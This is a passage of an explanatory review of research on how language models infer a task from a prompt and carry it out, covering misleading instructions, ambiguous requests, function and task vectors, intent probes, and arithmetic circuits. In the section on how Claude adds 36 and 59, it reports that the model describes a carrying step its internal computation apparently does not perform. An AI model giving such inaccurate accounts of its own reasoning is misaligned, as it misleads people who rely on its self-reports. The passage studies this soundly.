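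Pan and colleagues concede that even the abstract condition may not isolate learning. A model might recognise sentiment classification from the reviews and learn only that 0 stands for "negative" in this prompt. Abstract labels helped less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, which suggests the models still depended on what they had learned in training.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

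The same question arises when the prompt does contain an instruction. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for inference questions, which are about whether a first sentence implies a second. Some templates worded that question properly. Irrelevant templates had an unrelated remark between the sentences, such as "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." Misleading templates contained a different question, such as whether the passage was sports news.

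With a few labelled examples, every model did about as well with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. Each model did worse with at least one kind of misleading template, but most did as well with another kind as with proper instructions. The researchers used the examples to update the weights of every model except GPT-3, so the examples alone could have taught those models the task.

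In the cleaner test, which uses no examples, only the T0 family did much better than chance. Its developers had fine-tuned these models on many tasks phrased as instructions. The 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. T0++, which had the most varied training, was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between all the categories of instruction, but Webson and Pavlick still thought it did too well with the bad instructions.

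In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave the questions to people online to test the earlier assumption that people would do badly when the instruction was useless. For the misleading condition, they chose items on which the written instruction and the inference task required opposite answers. In one, a passage explains that male rabbits are bucks and females are does, and the question is whether the passage shares many words with the sentence "A Female rabbit is called a buck". The answer to the question as written is yes, but someone doing the inference task would answer no, because the passage doesn't imply the sentence.

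People handled irrelevant text much as the models did. When the text between the two sentences was a complaint about Middle English inflections, people answered the inference question correctly 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. People seem to default to inference when they see two sentences and a choice of yes or no. A model's success with an irrelevant prompt therefore doesn't show that it treats prompts differently from the way people do.

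People generally followed misleading instructions. T0++ and Flan-T5 (another instruction-trained model) tended to do the inference task anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people overall but inconsistent. When the instruction was to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, people correctly scored 0 on the inference task, while GPT-4 scored 1 because it gave the answers for inference instead. Still, the early conclusion that models ignore what instructions say was weaker for GPT-4, though Webson and colleagues couldn't tell which part of its training made the difference.

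### When the request leaves the task open

The instructions in those experiments were either clear or deliberately useless, whereas ordinary requests often give some useful information but not enough. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, the 2022 test in which each sentence had two features that a label could refer to, measured how well people and models recovered the intended feature from vague instructions and labelled examples. Models approached or exceeded human accuracy only if they had both 175 billion parameters and training on human feedback. The models in that test had only the prompt to work from, but an assistant can also ask the user what they want.

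In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) studied 14 recent models that could ask the user questions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden, in this case what the user wants.) The tasks came from shopping, professional work and coding. A second language model played the user. It was given the full request but started with something vague, such as "I need something to keep him busy" from a customer who wanted a toy excavator. The model being tested could talk to the user for up to 15 turns before committing to a task. After every turn, in a separate conversation, it ranked 15 candidate tasks, including the real one.

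The researchers describe each model's behaviour with three measures:

- The first guess is the position of the real task in the ranking after one turn, rescaled so that first place scores 1 and last place scores 0.
- The gain from interaction is the change in that score between the first turn and the turn on which the model commits.
- The time of commitment is the number of that turn.

When users started with the vaguest requests, the models ended up ranking the right task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding, compared with about 7% for picking at random. GPT-5.4 committed to a guess after one or two turns on average in every domain, while the small Qwen3.5-9B took between six and nine. Longer conversations didn't guarantee success, as Qwen3.5-9B identified the right product only 16% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4.

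These failures don't simply reflect a lack of skill at the tasks, because a model that reliably does a specified task can still be poor at finding out which task to do. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the shopping tasks when they received the full request, but their average scores for the real product's position when they committed to an answer ranged from 0.28 to 0.81.

Human assistants identified the right product 48% of the time, but that figure isn't comparable with the 22% above because it comes from 50 sessions on five products, with users who started from much more concrete requests. On the same products, the best model, GLM-5.1, reached 37% and the median was about 25%. When the models ranked the products after seeing the human assistants' conversations, their median rose to 49.5%. This suggests that the models could infer the task from a good conversation, but asked the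 wrong questions or too few in their own.

The researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and the scores changed with how the simulated user revealed its wishes, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as a general success rate for AI assistants. The gap between doing a task and identifying it is harder to dismiss, because it appeared between models that used the same simulator.

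### Riddles without the trick

A model can also infer the wrong task from a clear request if the request closely resembles something familiar. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. The question is still how this is possible, but the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday. The paper calls the altered version a "riddle riddle".

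Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each. A language model marked the models' answers, and its marks agreed well with a human checker's on a sample. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test, in which each model was given the first 40% of a genuine riddle and had to continue it word for word.

| Respondent | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles | Genuine riddles completed almost word for word |
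|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | Not tested |

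On average, the models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people did better on the altered ones. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles.

The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Each standard deviation of extra recall raised the odds of a correct answer by 43% on the genuine riddle and lowered them by 24% on the altered one. Testing only the genuine riddles would have put Claude Opus 4.6 first, without showing that it often applied the reasoning they require where it wasn't needed.

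Memorisation doesn't make the error inevitable, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it looked for a trick in only about 3% of its answers to the altered versions.

On the latent-task account, these models gave too much weight to "solve a riddle". Nearly every word of an altered riddle supports that task, and only a small change counts against it. Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that this is rational inference, since text that looks like a riddle almost always is one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the content calls for a trick. That is too strong a description of all nine models, which looked for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to genuine riddles but only 49.7% of those to altered ones. The changed words therefore had some effect, but often too little.

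None of the models used extended thinking, so the results don't show whether a model would notice the change if it worked through the question before answering. Accuracy is also slightly generous, because the main marking scheme accepted any answer that made logical sense. In another version of the cowboy question, where he arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, a model could say that the horse was called Sunday and get the mark while doing the wrong task. A stricter scheme that allowed only the intended answer produced the same overall pattern.

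### When a prompt identifies its task

The altered riddles contained everything a model needed to tell what they required. The vague shopping requests didn't, and no amount of careful reading could have fixed that. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, state what it takes for a prompt to identify its task in terms of information:

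I(Θ; C) = H(Θ), and I(Θ; Z) = I(Θ; C)

Θ is the intended task, C is the prompt, and Z is whatever the part of the system that produces the answer has to work with. H(Θ) is the uncertainty about the task before anyone sees the prompt, and I is the amount of that uncertainty that C or Z removes. The first condition requires the prompt to remove all of it. The second requires that nothing relevant gets lost inside the system. (How a model represents the task internally is a separate question, and the paper's division between interpreting a prompt and solving the task is only conceptual.)

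If two kinds of user are equally common, one wanting capitals and the other wanting largest cities, there is one bit of uncertainty about which task a user wants. The Tokyo prompt removes none of this uncertainty if both kinds of user type it, whereas a prompt that names the task removes all of it. Users can word their prompts in different ways, as long as no wording used by one kind leads the system to the other kind's task.

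A system can identify the task correctly and still behave wrongly. There must also be some prompt that can get it to do the task, and its target output must match the user's. A safety rule can prevent that match. In one of the paper's examples, a system that is not allowed to express high confidence that a patient needs urgent care will understate the risk, even if it has correctly identified what the doctor is asking for.

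When the prompt leaves too many tasks open, some error is unavoidable. Suppose there are K equally likely tasks, and any single way of responding to two of them has an average loss of at least δ. If at most B bits of information about the task get through, Mguni and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least

δ × (1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K)

whenever that is positive. With 16 tasks and one bit of information, the loss is at least half of δ, and more training data can't reduce it. The bound is weak for short lists of tasks. With only two it is never above zero, so it gives no guarantee of error for the Tokyo prompt even though the ambiguity is complete.

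Even when the prompt identifies the task completely, the model may have produced the right answer without using the instruction. A right answer is evidence that the instruction had an effect only to the extent that the model would have been less likely to give that answer without it. For many of the inference questions, the difference in likelihood is small, since models got around 80% of them right when a remark about Middle English replaced the instruction. "Yes" to the question about the rabbits is much better evidence, because a model that ignored the instruction and relied on inference would have said "no".

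## How the task is represented inside the model

If a model infers a task from the examples in its prompt, some information about that task has to reach the last token. In 2023 two research groups independently found a way to transfer this information between prompts. When they took a vector from a prompt with examples and inserted it into a prompt that contained only a new query, the model often did the task. Todd, Li and colleagues called their version a function vector (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023), and Hendel, Geva and Globerson called theirs a task vector (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023).

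### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues build the vector from the outputs of attention heads. For the task of naming capitals, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on many prompts, each with several country–capital pairs and a new country at the end. Keep only the prompts on which the model ranks the correct answer first.
2. For every attention head, average its output at the last token over these prompts. The average should keep what the prompts have in common and lose most of what is specific to Japan or Turkey.
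3. Shuffle the capitals among the examples, so that the pairs no longer show the task. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 2, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, average each head's effect over many tasks, and select the heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up the selected heads' averages for the capitals task. The sum is the function vector.
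6. Run the model on a prompt that contains only a country, add the vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the layers, and measure how often the model names the capital.

As equations, steps 3 and 5 are:

effect of head a = P(correct | shuffled prompt, a replaced by its average) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

v(task) = Σ (average output of head a on the task), over the selected heads

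In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues selected ten of the 448 heads. They used the same ten for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. These heads draw information mainly from the answers in the examples, such as "London" and "Seoul". The table gives average accuracy over six tasks: capitals, antonyms, capitalisation, translation into French, past tenses and plurals.

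| Model | Query alone | Query alone, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so 57.5% is roughly the share of GPT-J's ability that the vector restored. With the vector, GPT-J answered 46.1% of bare queries correctly on 34 other tasks, and Llama 2 answered 74.2%.

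The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capitals vector added, it continued with "you think of Amsterdam".

The vector seems to set off a procedure rather than supply the answer. Adding it in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests later layers are still needed to produce the capital. Todd and colleagues also decoded each vector with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate vector to see which words score highest. The capitals vector gave Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. The antonym vector gave words like "lesser" and "counterpart", and the translation vector gave nonsense.

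Each of those five cities is both the capital and the largest city of its country, so the words don't show which of the two tasks the vector encodes. The words also don't capture everything in the vector. When the researchers built a new vector to match the top 100 decoded words, accuracy fell from 83% to 58% on capitals and from 48% to 5% on antonyms.

Function vectors can, to some extent, be combined by adding and subtracting them. To get GPT-J to name the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item, added the vector for naming the first item's capital, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. GPT-J got 60% right with the resulting vector, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the combined task. The same arithmetic gave only 6% for translating the last word, compared with 45% with examples. The model apparently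 represents which item to use separately from what to do with it for some tasks but not for others.

### The task-vector method

Hendel and colleagues took the whole activation at the last token in one layer, rather than selecting heads. Their prompts used arrows, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and the vector came from the final arrow. To keep information about the real query out of the vector, they extracted it with a dummy query such as "Plum" in place of "Corn". They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation in the same layer with the vector. The later layers could therefore use the query and the vector, but not the examples.

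Across 18 tasks, models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples when the vector was used, compared with 10–20% without it. These results are higher than the function vector's on GPT-J, but they aren't fairly comparable because the tasks differed and Hendel and colleagues searched for the best layer.

In another test, the injected vector conflicted with the examples in the prompt. When the examples changed verbs from present to past tense and the vector encoded changing them to the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, such as taking the first item of a list when the examples showed the last, the model did the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. This is good evidence that the later layers rely mainly on the vector when both it and the examples are available, at least for simple tasks with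 one-token answers.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the two methods as alternative accounts, one in which a few heads carry the task through the network and another in which the model first computes a representation of the task and then applies it to the query. Models without extra training don't fit the second account as neatly, because *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that their task vectors are often weak and mixed up with information from the query. It adds a training objective that makes the model form cleaner ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds the heads with less computation. It builds its vectors from the way a head's output on a task deviates from a predicted average, which takes one run per prompt and no shuffled examples.

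### Heads whose output describes the task

A request can also state the task in words. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended the function-vector procedure from examples to instructions. Yang and colleagues, who cite its finding that instructions and examples rely on mostly different attention heads, looked for something the two have in common. Without one, the model would represent the instruction "name the capital" and a list of capitals as largely separate tasks.

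They applied the logit lens to individual heads and found some whose output describes the task instead of giving the answer. A head counts as a *lexical task head* for a prompt if at least one of its top ten decoded words is on a list of words describing the task. It counts as one for a whole style of prompt, such as instructions, if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. They studied 13 models from three families on 17 simple tasks, and their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

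The 25th head in layer 16 is one source of the "cities" label for the Tokyo prompt. When the prompt is "The company that produces Mini E is", the same head decodes to "companies", so its output varies with the task. For a given task, instructions and examples shared 73% of their lexical task heads on average.

Shared heads could still function differently, so Yang and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with one from another run. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts that worked, scaled them up, and inserted them into bare prompts like "Japan:". Averages from instructions and averages from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The patch recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. For tasks at the lower end, most of what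 the model needs must come from elsewhere, and Yang and colleagues call the mechanism partial.

The output of a second group, the retrieval heads, decodes to the answer, such as "Tokyo". When the researchers strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer, and did so more strongly.

Lexical task heads help explain why a small change of wording can make a model fail at a task it can do. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. Extra examples also activated more heads, and in 14 of the 17 tasks either the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy. Boosting the heads on failed prompts corrected some of the answers, which is stronger evidence that the heads affect accuracy than the correlation is.

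In other failures, a second task competed with the intended one. Yang and colleagues gave the model "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:" and wanted the car's producer, Dodge. But North Korea both makes the Hwasong-6 missile and is its country of origin, and the model answered "America". With ambiguous examples like this one, the heads for "producer" were weaker and those for "country" stronger than with clear examples. The model's activations contained some of each task, so it would be misleading to say that it had inferred either one outright.

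The method needs a list of task words written in advance, which is a weakness. Yang and colleagues got comparable heads when other language models wrote the lists, but with any list, the method can only confirm a task that somebody thought of. The threshold of one word in ten on a tenth of the prompts is also lenient. The logit lens returns only single words, so it might miss a task with no convenient name. A trained activation verbaliser, by contrast, is a second model that describes activations in sentences.

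### How the examples combine

A function vector is usually an average over many prompts, which conceals how the examples in any one prompt contribute to it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* separates them, mainly in the small model Gemma-2-2B. For each example, the researchers blocked attention so that the last token could draw information only from that example and the query. This gave the example a vector of its own. They then tried to rebuild the vector for the complete prompt as a weighted sum:

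v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depend on an example's position and are the same across a batch of prompts. The mean cosine similarity between the real and rebuilt vectors was at least 0.925 (identical directions score 1), and the sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation on average. Injecting the rebuilt vector into a bare prompt recovered most of the real one's effect on accuracy. So the examples' contributions combine roughly as a weighted sum, at least on simple word-to-word tasks.

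The examples in a prompt don't all count equally. The researchers made prompts in which two out of every three examples were ambiguous, such as "menu: menu", which could be either translation or copying. In one experiment on past tenses, three of the ten examples were unambiguous, so an even split would have given those three 30% of the function-vector heads' attention to examples. They got 32% when the examples couldn't draw information from each other, and 61% in the intact model, where later examples can draw on earlier ones. If the same holds for cities, "Turkey: Ankara" should weigh more than "England: London". This roughly matches the latent-task account, although in that account the London example would carry no weight at all.

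An attention head scores earlier tokens for relevance and copies information from them in proportion to the scores. Letting examples influence each other could improve either step. The researchers tested this by combining the scores from the intact model with the copied information from the restricted one, and vice versa. Better scores improved the function vector fairly consistently, whereas changes in the copied information sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

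For all the ambiguous tasks except capitalisation, replacing the examples with ones from an unrelated task did more damage than replacing the query, so the examples themselves seem to determine which examples the model relies on.

### When the task representation forms

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that a model's representation of the task is less steady than one built up gradually during reading and then kept. They used prompts in a "Q: … A: …" format, mostly on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and studied the activation at each formatting token. They tested whether a linear probe could tell from the activation which of 14 tasks the prompt contained, and whether patching the activation into a bare prompt could make the model do the task.

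After the first complete example, the probe identified the task almost perfectly at nearly every token. Some of this may come from vocabulary, since a list of countries and a list of verbs contain different words, but accuracy stayed high among tasks that used the same words. The second test succeeded mostly at the colon just before an answer. Activations from the "Q", the "A" and the line break had almost no effect on most tasks.

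A probe can detect a task at many points where the activation isn't enough to make the model perform it. But the colon after "Q" did carry some transferable information when Li and colleagues inserted it at the right place.

Transferable representations improved as the prompt got longer. A vector taken after more examples restored more accuracy, roughly in step with the model's own improvement.

Task representations could also be short-lived. When a prompt required different tasks on successive words, such as an antonym and then something else, the vector from the final colon generally supported only the first task. Representations of the later tasks appeared at the commas before their answers, though patching the commas alone didn't restore the full ability. A single measurement taken before the answer begins could therefore miss most of the tasks the model is about to perform.

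### What one vector leaves out

The vector never worked well on two of the 14 tasks, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three items. With 32 examples in the prompt, the models became much better at counting, but the vector taken from that prompt recovered less than half of their accuracy. Transfer also worked poorly on these tasks in Qwen3 models. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track a running state, which it may spread over several tokens or layers. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't inferred the task.

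Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a more general limit. They conjecture that an injected task vector works like a single example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. In a simplified transformer that learns linear relationships, the prediction from one blended example is

ŷ ∝ y\* (x\* · x)

where x\* and y\* are the blended input and output, x is the query, and the dot stands for an inner product, which is a single number. Whatever the query, the output is some multiple of y\*. This is a *rank-one* mapping, and a task that requires outputs in several independent directions is beyond it.

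Dong and colleagues designed a set of one-to-one mappings that no rank-one predictor can solve, and report that task vectors failed on them in practical language models too. Injecting several vectors into prompts with examples gave consistent improvements across a range of tasks. The rank-one formula shouldn't be applied too literally to a large model, because the model already has facts about capitals in its weights and may need the vector only to retrieve them. That would explain how one vector can work for many countries with different answers.

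Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, patched a small set of directions, or subspace, instead of a single vector. They compared prompts with consistent examples to corrupted ones in Llama-3-8B, where each activation has 4,096 dimensions. Patching a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Patching all the other dimensions restored none of it, and patching random subspaces of the same size did little. Swapping in the part that belonged to another relation moved the model's answers toward that relation. So for these tasks, most of the recoverable signal occupies less than 2% of the dimensions. Tang and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole mechanism, and they note that patching a subspace can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace to do the task.

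Choosing prompts by their answers can also hide a wrong task. Todd and colleagues extract their vectors from prompts that the model gets right, and Yang and colleagues compare heads across the two styles on such prompts. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds. But if a model asked for capitals is naming each country's largest city, it gets Japan right and Australia wrong. The filter then discards Australia, and the remaining prompts yield a vector that researchers would label "capital". Todd and colleagues report similar results when they include test queries that the model gets wrong, so there is no particular sign of this problem in their data. The filter can also exclude heads that matter only when the model reaches its answer in another way, including ways that lead to mistakes.

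### Intent that a model encodes but doesn't act on

The experiments so far involve tasks with a correct answer. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) examines a case closer to ordinary conversation, in which someone shares something they have made and may want it recognised as an achievement or evaluated critically. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, so its results need more confirmation than most of those above, but its controls are unusually thorough.

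Kwon trained a linear probe to identify a sender's intent from a language model's activation just before it replied. The 120 messages were about 60 objects and came in two versions, one where the sender is proud of the object and one where the sender wants blunt criticism. Both versions end with the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before them differs. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the probe identified the intent with 100% accuracy at its best layer, and it did equally well in five other models.

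A probe can succeed by picking up on wording, so Kwon tested it on phrasings it hadn't been trained on. A classifier that only counted words got 48% on these, no better than guessing. Probes trained on randomly reassigned labels reached at most 61% at the layers reported. The probe might also have been detecting whether the sender made a request, since only the second kind of sender did. But when both senders explicitly asked for something, one for celebration and the other for criticism, the probe still scored 90–100% across four models, compared with 69% for counting words.

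When the sender did not state the intent and the model had to infer it, for instance from the object being a birthday present or part of a portfolio, the probe scored 87–95%. This result is less clear-cut because a method using only word counts scored 65%.

In its replies, however, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave recognition without unsolicited feedback only 65% of the time when the sender wanted recognition. Two other models did so 57% and 60% of the time, and the remaining three 82–93% of the time. The replies were classified automatically using a word list. Three people (Kwon and two independent raters) checked 60 of them without knowing which condition each came from, and their majority verdict agreed with the list on 88%.

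Kwon also pushed the model toward the intended behaviour by adding a direction derived from the probe at a later layer. This raised the 65% to 98%, compared with 93% for an explicit instruction. None of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect in either of the two models tested. But in one Qwen model, the intervention also suppressed criticism that senders had asked for, cutting the share of replies that gave any from 77% to 7%.

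The evidence that the model ignores an intent it has represented is weaker than the probe's perfect score suggests. The sender's first sentence states the intent, so finding it in the activations is not very surprising. The probe also doesn't show that the model uses the feature the probe detects. Steering failed at the layer where the probe did best and worked only at later layers. Kwon describes the direction that worked as closely tied to the representation but doesn't claim that they are the same. On a different contrast, whether someone wanted support or help with a problem, the probe scored 71–86%, but steering along random directions changed the replies as much as steering along the learned one, which Kwon reports as a null result. People could also disagree about whether the model's reply ignores the intent, since a kind reader might well offer a proud builder one small suggestion.

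Even on a cautious reading, a model's activations can distinguish two requests that its replies treat much alike. Li and colleagues could detect tasks at tokens whose activations couldn't make the model perform them, and some of Yang and colleagues' failed prompts contained the right task signal, but it was too weak. So a model can encode a task without performing it. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, a probe might still find "capital" in its activations, and the error would then have come after the model worked out what the user wanted. If a model answers "Tokyo" when asked for Japan's capital and a probe finds "capital", the answer may still have come from a simple association with Japan and been the same without that encoding.

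## How one task is carried out by different mechanisms

Once a model has worked out what a prompt asks for, there is usually more than one way to do it. For example, to add 36 and 59, a child might add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry 1, while an adult might add 60 and take 1 away. Both get 95, so the answer doesn't show which method each used.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers when it answers without writing out any steps. Its researchers broke the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and worked out which features influenced which others. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model used two parallel paths, rather than a memorised table of sums or the carrying method taught in schools. One path estimated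 the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out the last digit exactly.

Some of the features on these paths work like entries in a lookup table. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". An online review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues' full analysis, describes another that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. If the rough path narrows the answer to the numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5, so the two paths together give the answer without carrying a 1.

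When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without any such guide. Barez and colleagues classify the explanation as incomplete because it leaves out the lookup features, and they describe such failures as "lossy, not false". But if nothing in the model carries a 1, this explanation seems false as well, because it includes a step that never happened. It would be only incomplete if Claude also carries the 1 somewhere the researchers didn't see. This is possible because, as Anthropic acknowledges, its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

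The two methods can fail on different problems. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, and so would Claude if its rough estimate were ten too low. But forgetting to carry can't affect 31 + 24, which needs no carrying, while a bad estimate could still give 45 instead of 55.

### A bag of heuristics

Claude's two paths could be specific to one model or one sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four other models and all four basic operations. Their main results come from Llama-3-8B, which reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token. They gave it prompts like "226 - 68 =" and used activation patching to find which components affected the answer. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer.

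Such a set of components and connections is called a circuit when researchers propose it as the mechanism for a behaviour. The usual test of a circuit is its faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is switched off:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, and "nothing" is the model with every component switched off. If m is 10 for the full model, 2 for nothing and 9.2 for the circuit, faithfulness is (9.2 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.9. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than nothing. Nikankin and colleagues switched off each component by replacing its output with its average over all their arithmetic prompts, rather than with zero, which is rarely used. For m, they used the score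 of the right answer relative to that of the highest-scoring token. Their circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. They treat faithfulness as a stand-in for accuracy, but a score of 0.96 doesn't mean the circuit got 96% of sums right.

The researchers then looked inside the circuit's MLPs. A neuron in an MLP is a single number, and the higher it is, the more strongly the layer adds a particular vector to the activation. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many responded to simple patterns in the numbers. For example, one was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to properties of one operand, such as 226 being even. For 226 − 68, many neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, which ends up with the highest score even though no single neuron picks it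 out. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

They could sort 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic, but a neuron can match a pattern without affecting the answer. They therefore ran two experiments in which they set neurons to zero:

- They switched off all the neurons of one type and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a larger fall than on the others.
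- They took one prompt at a time, predicted from its numbers which heuristics should apply, and switched off neurons of those types. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

The second experiment is the stronger evidence, because the researchers could predict from a sum alone which neurons it depended on. They also compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

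Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. Adding up the support from many small rules is also a procedure, so the first claim is best read as meaning that the models have no single general method like carrying. The conclusion may not extend to models that read numbers one digit at a time, since the methods people use depend on separating the digits. Some networks do seem to work by digit. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites Quirke and Barez's finding that transformers split multi-digit addition into parallel streams, one per digit, and use different algorithms for different positions.

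### The clock and the pizza

The bag of heuristics makes mistakes, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that even very small networks with perfect accuracy can use different methods for the same task. They trained transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their version had 59 hours instead of 12.

Many of the networks represented each number t as a point on a circle:

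t → (cos wt, sin wt), where w = 360° × k / p

Here p is the number of hours, and k is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. On an ordinary clock, p is 12, k is 1 and w is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. A network can do this by multiplying coordinates, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb
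sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

For 10 + 3, the points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The formulas give (0.87, 0.5), which is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The pizza algorithm doesn't multiply the coordinates. It averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For 10 + 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

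The two algorithms give each candidate answer c a slightly different score:

clock score = cos w(a + b − c)
pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

Both scores are normally highest when c is the right answer. But the pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The table shows the factor's effect on a 12-hour clock with a single circle.

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score: right answer / nearest wrong answer | Pizza score: right answer / nearest wrong answer |
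|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 0.97 / 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 0.26 / 0.22 |
| 8 + 2 | 10 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

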